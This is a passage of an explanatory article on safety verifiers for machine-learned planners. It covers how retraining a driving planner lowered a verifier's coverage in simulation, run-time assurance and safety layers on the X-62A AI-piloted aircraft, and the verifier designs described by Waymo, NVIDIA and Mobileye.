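| Late-braking hazards | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyclist hazards | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| All hazardous plans | 100 | 20 | 35 |
| Verifier's coverage | 82% | 50% | 33% |
| Accidents predicted from the original 82% | 18 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Actual accidents | 18 | 10 | 23.5 |

The verifier is the same in all three columns. Its coverage falls because training mostly removes the mistakes that it was good at catching.

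Fixing late braking alone makes the car safer, but the shortcut predicts only about a third of the accidents that occur. If the update also adds bad turns, the planner makes 65% fewer hazardous plans than before, yet the car has almost a third more accidents. The accident rate rises because the planner makes new mistakes that the verifier seldom catches, and an update that only removed mistakes could not raise it. The regression faults described earlier show that retraining can introduce new mistakes.

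### Why coverage belongs to a pair

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010), Popov and Strigini had already worked out the general result for any component with a checker. Engineers had long argued about whether separately written programs fail independently, but they accepted checkers as obviously good practice, plausibly because checkers are simpler. Popov and Strigini showed that checkers are just as difficult to assess as separately written programs.

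For each situation x, let θ(x) be the chance that the planner makes a hazardous plan, and C(x) the chance that the verifier deals with it. Averaged over situations according to how often they occur,

P(accident) = mean θ × (1 − mean C) − Cov(θ, C)

The covariance is positive if the planner fails mostly where the verifier is strong. In the example above, if the car meets stopped traffic and cyclists equally often, mean C is 50% for all three planners, but the covariance is positive for the original planner and negative for the one with bad turns. A tester who measures coverage separately in each situation and averages the results leaves out the covariance. Since its sign is unknown, the tester cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

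Coverage therefore depends on the particular planner as well as the verifier. Popov and Strigini point out that a change to the planner could make the whole system worse unless the planner still correctly handles every situation it handled correctly before.

They also question the common practice of measuring coverage by deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the checker catches. This is reasonable for computer faults caused by radiation, because a stronger beam produces much the same mix of faults more often. Design mistakes don't come from a physical process like this. A test with artificially bad trajectories measures how well a verifier catches those trajectories, but the planner's own mistakes may be quite different.

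### The simulated car

Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. A single neural network drove the car, turning sensor data directly into driving commands. They trained it by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) and saved a copy at each of five stages of training.

The verifier used lidar and no machine learning. It compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the object was within the braking distance.

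The researchers planned a trip from each of 150 places in the simulated city. They ran each trip at four levels of traffic: 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, twice the pedestrians, twice the vehicles, or twice both. Four random variations of each combination gave 2,400 scenarios. Every saved planner went through all of them in two steps:

1. The planner drove without the verifier until it crashed or reached its destination, while the simulator recorded its actions.
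2. The simulator replayed those actions with the verifier running. The verifier could raise alerts at any time but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the car then avoided the crash, the verifier got credit for preventing it.

Replaying the recorded actions ensured that the verifier was tested on the same hazard. If the verifier had been able to brake at any point in the trip, an early false alarm could have delayed the car and changed what happened afterwards.

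### Safer alone, less safe with the verifier

Averaging the published figures over the four levels of traffic gives the following:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, planner alone | Verifier's coverage | Crashes per km, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The stage 5 planner was the safest at every level of traffic when used alone, but with the verifier it crashed more often than the stage 2 planner at every level. The increase was largest, at 18%, with twice the vehicles. In that traffic, the stage 5 planner alone crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 planner, but coverage dropped from 75% to 60%. In the lightest traffic, the increase with the verifier was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

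The shortcut of combining the stage 5 planner's own crash rate with the coverage measured at stage 2 would have missed this. It predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

The verifier still prevented between 54% and 76% of each planner's crashes, so the experiment is no argument for removing it. More training did not usually make the car less safe. With the verifier, the stage 5 planner did better than those from stages 1, 3 and 4 at every level of traffic. Only the stage 2 planner did better than stage 5, because it made mistakes that the verifier could handle better. A developer who compared stage 5 only with stage 4 would have seen fewer crashes both with and without the verifier, and would not have known that an earlier version was safer.

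The published results do not divide the crashes by type, so they do not show which mistakes became more common. The planner could also have reduced coverage just by learning to drive faster, which would leave the verifier less room to stop the car.

### Does this happen in better machines?

Even the stage 5 planner, running on its own, crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres, far more often than any car fit for the road. The experiment also tested only one network and one fairly basic verifier. Terrosi and colleagues say it proves that the problem can occur but does not show how common it is in real cars.

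The set-up also favoured the verifier, because false interventions could not cause crashes. The false alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%. If that is a share of the simulator's ten steps per second, the verifier raised a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average, though the alarms probably came in bursts. Between stages 1 and 5, the rate doubled at the two traffic levels with extra vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a planner could learn bold manoeuvres that are safe by themselves but trigger risky braking by the verifier.

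Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a robot experiment, reported in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged robots to play a simulated game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A learned verifier corrects actions that it predicts will lead to a violation. They trained planners by four methods without this verifier, then added it.

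One method stopped each training game at the first violation. Its planners played 84.2% of their games safely without the verifier and 87.6% with it. Another method adjusted a penalty for violations during training, and its planners went from 69.1% to 91.5%. The verifier removed about a fifth of the unsafe games for the first method and almost three-quarters for the second. With the verifier, the first method's planners were less safe than the second's, although they had been safer without it. This reversal could be chance, because the final difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. The difference in how much the verifier helped is less likely to be chance.

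Research on driving verifiers does not always measure what share of each planner's hazardous plans the verifier catches. *DriveVer* (2026), for example, reports that adding one verifier to several learned driving planners improves their scores on a driving benchmark. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that share.

### What each design has to reassess

The safety of a layered design depends on how often the planner produces hazardous plans and what share of them the verifier catches. Retraining the planner can change both, so Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the two components together after every change to the planner. Measuring them separately is therefore much less convenient.

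Road testing after every update would take far too long, so developers will depend heavily on simulation. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes tests that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor to count the failures it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. Developers could also use Popov and Strigini's condition as a release rule and reject any update that fails a scenario the old planner passed. This would catch many harmful updates, but only those that fail in scenarios the developers thought to include.

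The safety claim for a sole-safety-system design does not use the planner's record, but it still depends on the planner if the verifier's coverage was measured with only that planner. In the two-hazard example, the designer could not claim 82% coverage, because a future planner might make only bad turns. The claim would have to use the 10% figure for bad turns, and even that is an average over many different turns. To retrain the planner freely, the designer needs a verifier that performs well enough on every kind of hazard, or strong evidence that the verifier is perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense.

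Developers need to know which evidence an update has made invalid. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes labelling the parts of a safety case and expressing each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula, so that software can search for evidence that no longer holds. Its example is camera-based emergency braking on a factory vehicle. In a layered design, the verifier's coverage should carry a label that links it to the planner.

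Updating the planner may also invalidate its monitor's calibration, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control. The survey recommends testing the new planner together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback. The risk is probably greater if the monitor examines the inside of the network it checks. In tests on camera-guided aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that such monitors were more sensitive to disturbances that affected the network.

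The verifier can become outdated even if nobody retrains the planner. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle steering around obstacles with a verifier that calculated braking distance from the vehicle's mass, speed and braking force. If the vehicle becomes heavier and the verifier still uses the old mass, it will let the vehicle get too close to obstacles. In the simulations, such changes caused collisions until the researchers updated the verifier. They propose linking the verifier to the vehicle's engineering models, so that a change recorded there updates the verifier automatically and shows whether the planner needs retraining. The link would not help with brake wear that nobody had measured.

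### Training with the verifier switched on

The planner in the CARLA experiment learned without the verifier. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether using the verifier's alerts in training would further reduce the verifier's coverage. In many later studies, the verifier corrects the planner's unsafe proposals during training, and the planner learns from the results. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), this lets the planner learn on the same system that developers will evaluate.

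*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a verifier need not make the planner worse at its task. The theorem assumes a perfect verifier, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. A planner that trains and later operates with this verifier can eventually perform as well as the best possible safe planner. Developers need to compute the verifier only once for any number of planners, as long as the machine and the definition of failure stay the same.

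The theorem doesn't contradict Terrosi and colleagues, because a perfect verifier has 100% coverage with any planner. Real verifiers may have less. In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations with a verifier that checked whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. A verifier that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than the two training methods that used no verifier.

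Wu and colleagues found that training robots with a verifier had practical benefits even though the verifier was imperfect. In a version of their game with one attacker and one defender, robots trained with the verifier played safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% to 76.6% for robots given the same verifier only after training. In the symmetrical game, training with the verifier gave no clear safety advantage over the best of the other methods, but robots trained this way won far more often. Robots that had not trained with the verifier kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, and the verifier's frequent corrections disrupted their play.

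Suppose a planner is trained this way with a verifier that limits the car to 10 metres per second. Whether the planner proposes 12 or 30, the car travels at 10 and the planner gets the same reward, so training doesn't favour the less dangerous proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that proposing 30 lowers the reward more than proposing 12.

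Missed interventions are more worrying. *RECREG* (2026), which trains a task planner alongside a backup, warns that if a verifier wrongly allows unsafe actions early in training, the planner may get stuck proposing the ones that earn a high reward. Training would then favour the mistakes the verifier misses, and coverage would fall for the reason Terrosi and colleagues feared. Penalising corrections would not prevent this, because the verifier does not correct actions it wrongly accepts.

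Abrupt takeovers can also interfere with learning. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports experiments in which training with a Simplex-style switch gradually became unstable. The paper attributes this to frequent interventions, which made the training data jump between the planner's behaviour and the safe controller's.

### Whether planners come to rely on the verifier

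A planner that trains with a verifier may never learn to stay safe without it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training 880 planners and running them with and without a verifier. Most of the tasks involved docking one simulated spacecraft with another without approaching too fast. The results below are for one common learning algorithm and a verifier that took over when its backup controller could not guarantee a safe recovery from the planner's next action.

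| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with verifier | Success without verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that planners "sometimes" become dependent on the verifier. Even planners trained the same way differed, depending on the random numbers used in training. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, planners succeeded every time with or without the verifier.

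Planners come to depend on these verifiers partly because of what makes the verifiers useful. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as an advantage that the planner only has to learn its task, not how to avoid danger. But *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that such a planner never encounters some situations, and suggests withdrawing the verifier gradually as the planner becomes safer. For a car, this would have to happen in simulation.

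A planner's dependence on the verifier does not weaken the safety claim in a sole-safety-system design, because that claim does not rely on the planner. In a layered design, it can make the planner look much better than it is. A planner that has driven without accidents under a verifier's supervision may still make many hazardous plans, so developers should count its rejected proposals and also test it in simulation with the verifier off. The two-dimensional docking planners would look excellent with their 92% success rate under the verifier, but they failed about two times in three without it.

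Replacing the verifier can also cause problems, because the planner has adapted to the old one. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner's reward dropped when the researchers first updated the verifier during training, then recovered as the planner adjusted. A company that improves its verifier may therefore have to retrain the planner. In a layered design, it would then have to measure the coverage of the new pair.

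## The X-62A aircraft: learned pilots inside several safety layers

Since December 2022, learned planners have flown a full-sized fighter aircraft, the X-62A. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate how other aircraft handle. Engineers have sometimes changed the learned planner, which the programme calls the "agent", and flown again within hours. That leaves far too little time to reassess the planner and verifier together, which Terrosi and colleagues recommend. The engineers could fly again so soon because automatic protection and the pilots in the cockpit were meant to keep the flights safe even if the agent flew badly.

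### The flights from 2022 to 2026

The Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supplied AI agents through its Air Combat Evolution programme, and the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied others. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent at long range, and DARPA's fought simulated AI opponents at close range.

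In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI won, and said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

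The programme has since moved beyond dogfights. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had flown the aircraft in a missile-evasion exercise (The Aviationist, 2026). In April, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026). By July an agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. Engineers had added a kit to this aircraft without changing its core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026).

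### Constraints in training

The innermost safety layer is what the agent learns. The simulations for the dogfighting agents at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, but developers added them before the real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

Test pilots found further problems in the air. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one developer's account of its own work, describes an agent that closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested limiting closing speed according to distance to the target, and engineers added this limit to the training. Shield AI reports that flights immediately became safer and more precise, but gives no figures.

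Training can correct a bad habit that somebody has noticed, so the outer layers have to act less often, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will behave well in a new situation. The agent also learns its tactics and its caution from the same simulator, so a flaw in the simulator can affect both. Shield AI found that simulated flight did not exactly match real flight. A safety analyst would therefore treat training constraints as part of the planner, not as a separate layer.

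### Run-time assurance and limits on commands

Aviation engineers call a verifier that works during flight *run-time assurance*. The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to use it to contain a function that is too complex for ordinary certification. As in Simplex, a monitor switches control to a recovery function when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. Engineers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a level that matches the risk, but they don't have to assure the complex function to that level.

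Some run-time assurance adjusts commands instead of switching controllers. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a system of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin to any limit along that predicted path is h. Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

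command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the mixing starts, and λ stays at 1 if h falls below zero. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude and β is 0.01 per foot. With a margin of 500 feet, the backup command has a weight of 0.7%, which a pilot would hardly notice. At 100 feet its weight is 37%, and at zero it replaces the pilot's command.

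Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and *load factor* (the g-force on the aircraft). This was a modest version of Koopman and colleagues' test with a malicious planner, and even a determined pilot may not find the worst possible commands in five flights. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits. When the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the load exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded after a short delay. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind or overshoot, so designers need to set the software's limit somewhat below the real one.

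A human flew all of these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports earlier tests of a related system over a neural network, but only in simulation, with a model of the X-62A.

In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler reports that the April 2026 flights included safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, but gives no results for these rules.

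Command limits catch a bad command before it moves the aircraft. But they rely on the aircraft's own measurements of altitude, speed and position, so a wrong reading can cause errors in both the limiter and the agent.

### Automatic trips

The X-62A also has "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software altogether, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The limits can cover airspeed, load factor, roll rate and the angle at which the wings meet the air. They are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, which leaves the pilot some room to recover.

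Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it added AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. An official from the laboratory's programme told Edwards Air Force Base that the safety trips allowed the team to update agents and fly them again within hours.

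Trips catch violent manoeuvres and loss of control, but they miss an aircraft flying smoothly towards another one, because it can stay within every speed and load limit. Trips and the safety pilot's own interventions also share a fallback, since both rely on the pilot to fly the aircraft afterwards.

### Ground collision avoidance and the last moment

Ordinary F-16s have a separate verifier for one hazard, flying into the ground. Singletary and colleagues explain that such crashes used to be the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and that hard turns can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. The *automatic ground collision avoidance system* compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

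The system should act only at the last moment when it can still prevent the crash. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll level and then pulls up at 5 g, it loses about 235 metres in all. A system that acted two seconds earlier would take over at about 435 metres, so pilots could not continue this dive below that height even if they had it under control.

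Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would often intervene needlessly. Pilots might then stop trusting it or switch it off. A hard pull-up can also be dangerous, and the system is required to recover without harming the pilot or the aircraft. But waiting leaves little margin for error. In the example, a half-second delay uses up 50 metres.

The service record comes from human pilots, whose failures include blacking out. A learned agent does not black out but may fail in other ways, so the verifier may catch a different share of its failures. The X-62A dogfights provide little evidence about this because they had a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

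Protection against hitting another aircraft is less settled. A 2015 project at the school used conventional software to fly one aircraft into formation with another. An automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection.

### Safety pilots and test rules

Safety pilots can respond to dangers that nobody has written down as a limit, but they need time. Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,200 mph would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot has to recognise a dangerous approach before they are that close. In the dogfights, the human pilot in the other F-16 could also turn away, which added a safety layer outside the X-62A.

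Test rules make the pilots' task easier. Shield AI lists criteria for stopping a dogfight, including dropping below the minimum altitude or closing to within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft. These rules catch a risky situation before it becomes an emergency, but they depend on the same people and instruments to detect violations.

Other rules keep the pilots independent of the automatic layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) specifies daylight, clear weather and no other traffic nearby for a proposed test of a learned controller. A pilot who can see the other aircraft can tell when its reported position is wrong. In cloud or at night, the pilot would have to rely much more on the same data as the software.

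### Looking for unsafe commands

Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at or working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted to find the hazards in such an arrangement before anyone built it. They used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that VTT suggested for autonomous machines. Analysts who use it proceed as follows:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
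2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the information it receives.
3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when it should not be, too early or late, or too long or short.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could arise, and write requirements to prevent it.

A command to pull up is unsafe if it comes too late in a dive, or if it comes promptly when another aircraft is just overhead. In the second case, every part may be working as designed.

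The proposed "Have Leash" test was hypothetical and separate from the dogfights. A neural network would fly either the X-62A or a modified Learjet into formation with a piloted aircraft. A command filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range, with automatic trips and a safety pilot as backup. Hobbs and colleagues identified six hazards: coming too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, manoeuvring too aggressively, losing the test data, and failing to carry out the planned test.

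Much of the analysis concerns the verifier itself. The table gives some of the ways in which the filter could create a hazard:

| Unsafe behaviour | Possible cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into the other aircraft's turbulent wake | The filter has no information about wakes | The safety pilot watches for it |
| Takes the aircraft past a trip limit | The aircraft is in a state the filter was not built for | Engineers design the filter to work within all the trip limits |
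| Corrects a command too late | The calculation takes too long | The filter must finish well within its time slot |
| Commands the wrong speed | The filter uses feet per second and the next component expects knots | Both must use the same units |
| Starts when the aircraft is already too close | Someone switched the filter off and on again in flight | The display warns the crew first |

The mix-up of units would make the commanded speed almost 70% too high, even if the neural network had asked for a safe one.

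### How the layers depend on each other

The analysis also shows how an inner layer can weaken an outer one. Hobbs and colleagues wanted the network to learn four "soft" constraints, which the filter would not enforce. One was to stay level with or below the other aircraft when within 500 feet of it, so that the safety pilot could keep it in sight. Violating this constraint would break no hard limit but could leave the pilot unable to judge the distance. Even within its limits, the network could also put the pilot under enough physical stress to slow their reactions.

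The outer layers share parts too. In the proposed design, the pilot's request to take over goes through the trip system, which operates the switch. A fault in the trip system could block both the automatic trip and the pilot's request, so Hobbs and colleagues require the system to hand control to the pilot whenever it has a fault. The network, filter, trips and pilot also receive the same measurements from the aircraft, and the view from the cockpit is the main independent check.

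Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to decide what rates of missed and false interventions are acceptable, and describe their requirements as early-stage.

### What tests with pilots aboard cannot show

The X-62A flights are good evidence that safety layers can make it practical to test an unproven agent, but weaker evidence of how safe the agents are. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilots never had to take control from the AI during 21 flights before the dogfights, although Kohler's total of 21 seems to include the dogfights. Even if every flight had used the same agent, 21 flights without a takeover would show only, with 95% confidence, that pilots would need to take over in at most 13% of flights. The engineers kept changing the agents, so the record for any one of them is shorter.

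The aircraft may also have needed its pilots even if the switch was never used, because the trips give control to a pilot automatically and Kohler does not report how many trips occurred. On an aircraft with nobody aboard, software would have to take over after a trip and fly to safety. That software would become part of the trusted base, and flights in which a pilot takes over instead cannot test it.

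DARPA intends the work to lead to teams of uncrewed combat aircraft. These may have to fly at night, in cloud, or against an enemy who interferes with their sensors, when the rules that made the tests safe would no longer apply. Disconnecting the agent and flying straight and level is reasonable over a test range but could get the aircraft shot down in combat. A military designer would have to decide how much risk of a crash to accept to keep the agent in control.

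## Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye: verifiers in production cars

When a safety layer disconnects the X-62A's agent, a pilot takes over, but a robotaxi has no pilot, so its maker has to build every layer into the car. Waymo checks each finished plan, NVIDIA runs a second driving system beside the first, and Mobileye mainly duplicates the sensing. The three companies describe these arrangements fairly clearly but publish few measurements of them, so outsiders can work out what each company would need to show but not whether it has done so.

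### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis, which drive themselves under defined conditions and need nobody ready to take over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is meant to act as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement "non-negotiable" and describes the layer as "AI-based", with techniques such as reinforcement learning. The description does not include how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it is wrong to do so, or what the car does next.

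A learned verifier can judge scenes that a simple one cannot. The lidar check in Certified Control cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and a map of free space does not show that a traffic light is red. A neural network can learn to recognise bags, rocks and red lights, so it can catch more kinds of bad plan and reject fewer good ones.

But nobody can prove such a network correct, so it cannot be the "possibly perfect" channel that Littlewood and Rushby wanted. Waymo has to estimate the network's miss rate from data. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 hazardous plans, testers need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. If the planner produces one hazardous plan every 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles of driving. A fleet covering three million miles a week would need ten weeks, and would have to start again whenever Waymo retrained either network. Waymo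 drives millions of miles a week and simulates far more, so it is unusually well placed to collect this evidence. The simulated miles help only if the planner makes the same kinds of mistake in simulation as on the road.

The planner and verifier may also share their perception. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a single large model whose encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other outputs. Its decoder generates trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". The car runs smaller networks trained to imitate this model. If the validation layer depends on the same objects and signals as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the encoder misses. Waymo calls the layer independent, but a safety analyst would need to know whether its perception is independent too.

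### What 200 million miles measure

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Earlier, when the total was well over 100 million, Waymo claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This record is more useful to a passenger than any description of the car's architecture, but it is evidence about the whole car, including its sensors, maps and the choice of where it drives.

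Two cars could each crash once per million miles even if they relied on their verifiers to very different degrees. Suppose the first car's planner makes a hazardous plan every 1,000 miles and its verifier catches 99.9% of them, while the second car's planner makes one every 100,000 miles and its verifier catches 90%. Each design would have about 200 crashes in 200 million miles, so we could not distinguish them by their crash records. But if a software fault disabled the verifier, the first car would crash every 1,000 miles and the second every 100,000. Only the first company could plausibly base most of its safety claim on its verifier.

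The miles also come from many versions of the software. Separating the effects of the layers would require a log of rejected plans and a simulation of what each would have led to. Vitelli and colleagues made a similar comparison by simulating SafetyNet with and without its rules, and they recorded why the rules took over. The main reasons included paths that left the drivable surface or met the predicted position of another road user. Such a breakdown for Waymo's layer would help show which of the planner's mistakes it catches.

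Waymo's claims fit a layered design better than one that relies on a single safety system. Waymo calls the validation layer essential, but it also tests the planner extensively, and its crash record reflects the combined performance of both.

### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA supplies computers and driving software to carmakers. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, its end-to-end network does the core driving while a "classical" stack of conventional modules runs in parallel. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver must supervise it. Mercedes plans to use both stacks in a Level 4 S-Class, according to eeNews Europe. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (October 2026) that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects presented at an NVIDIA event was yet a full commercial service. The driverless version therefore has no record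 comparable to Waymo's.

NVIDIA's staff have given different descriptions of how the car chooses between its two stacks. In January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to the simpler system when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car chose the safest and most comfortable path, usually the network's. In September, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described an arbitration layer that evaluates a trajectory from each stack and selects one in real time (Nikkei Business, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで*, 2026).

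These may all be descriptions of one component, but the difference matters because low confidence is an unreliable trigger. A network that has never encountered an overturned lorry may be confident that the road is clear. Comparing the trajectories avoids that problem, but the arbiter then needs a sound view of the scene to compare them against. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a disagreement between two different driving systems does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are.

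Suppose the end-to-end network proposes a dangerous path with probability pE, and the classical stack with probability pC. If exactly one path is dangerous, the arbiter picks it with probability a. With independent failures,

P(dangerous path) = pE × pC + [pE × (1 − pC) + pC × (1 − pE)] × a

If each stack fails 1 time in 1,000 and the arbiter chooses at random (a = 1/2), the whole system also fails 1 time in 1,000, so the second stack adds nothing. If the arbiter picks wrongly 1 time in 100, the system fails about 21 times in a million, and the arbiter's mistakes cause 95% of those failures. The arbiter has to be wrong less than about 1 time in 2,000 before coincident failures of the two stacks cause most of the system's failures.

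The car thus has two layers of planning, but when they disagree, its safety may depend on a single component, the arbiter that chooses between them. For cars that must keep driving after a failure, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the logic that switches between normal and fallback operation to choose the right channel to ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, and to do so before the failure becomes critical. Determining which of two plausible paths is safer is harder than switching after a fault, and careful development of the arbiter's code does not guarantee that it will choose the safer path.

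NVIDIA has outside assessments of parts of its system. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani lists an operating system that conforms to ASIL D, a certified cybersecurity process, and an independent assessment of the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The operating system matters a great deal because a crash there could stop both stacks. None of these assessments measures how often the arbiter chooses the wrong path, and neither does the CLA's top European safety rating, which covers crash protection and driver assistance such as emergency braking.

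RoboHorizon reports that the CLA demonstration ran both stacks on one chip. In that setup, a chip failure would stop both, which is tolerable only because a driver is present. NVIDIA offers a platform with redundant hardware for driverless cars.

NVIDIA also offers guardrails for robotaxis that are closer to a conventional verifier. As NVIDIA described them in June 2026, these are deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. If they act on whichever path the arbiter has chosen, they could catch some of the arbiter's mistakes, at least for hazards the rules cover.

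### Mobileye's separate sensing systems

Many self-driving cars combine data from all their sensors into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two complete models instead, one built from cameras and the other from radar and lidar. Mobileye tested each in a separate fleet, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. In the finished car, the camera system is the main one and the radar and lidar system is a backup.

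Mobileye concentrates on sensing because it treats planning as a separate problem. Its planner must follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rules for safe distances, so Mobileye sets a goal of zero planning failures, meaning that the car never causes an accident under the rules' assumptions. Perception has no such rules, so Mobileye measures it by *mean time between failures*. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) want this figure for the whole car to be at least as good as for human drivers. They also require the car to avoid unreasonable risks, because the human average includes people who drive drunk or while texting.

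The car needs a rule for combining its sensing systems. If it brakes whenever either of two systems detects an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both miss it, but it also brakes for every false detection by either system. With three systems, it can follow the majority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that if each system is wrong with probability at most p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3cp², where c allows for some dependence between the systems. The bound applies to both missed obstacles and false detections.

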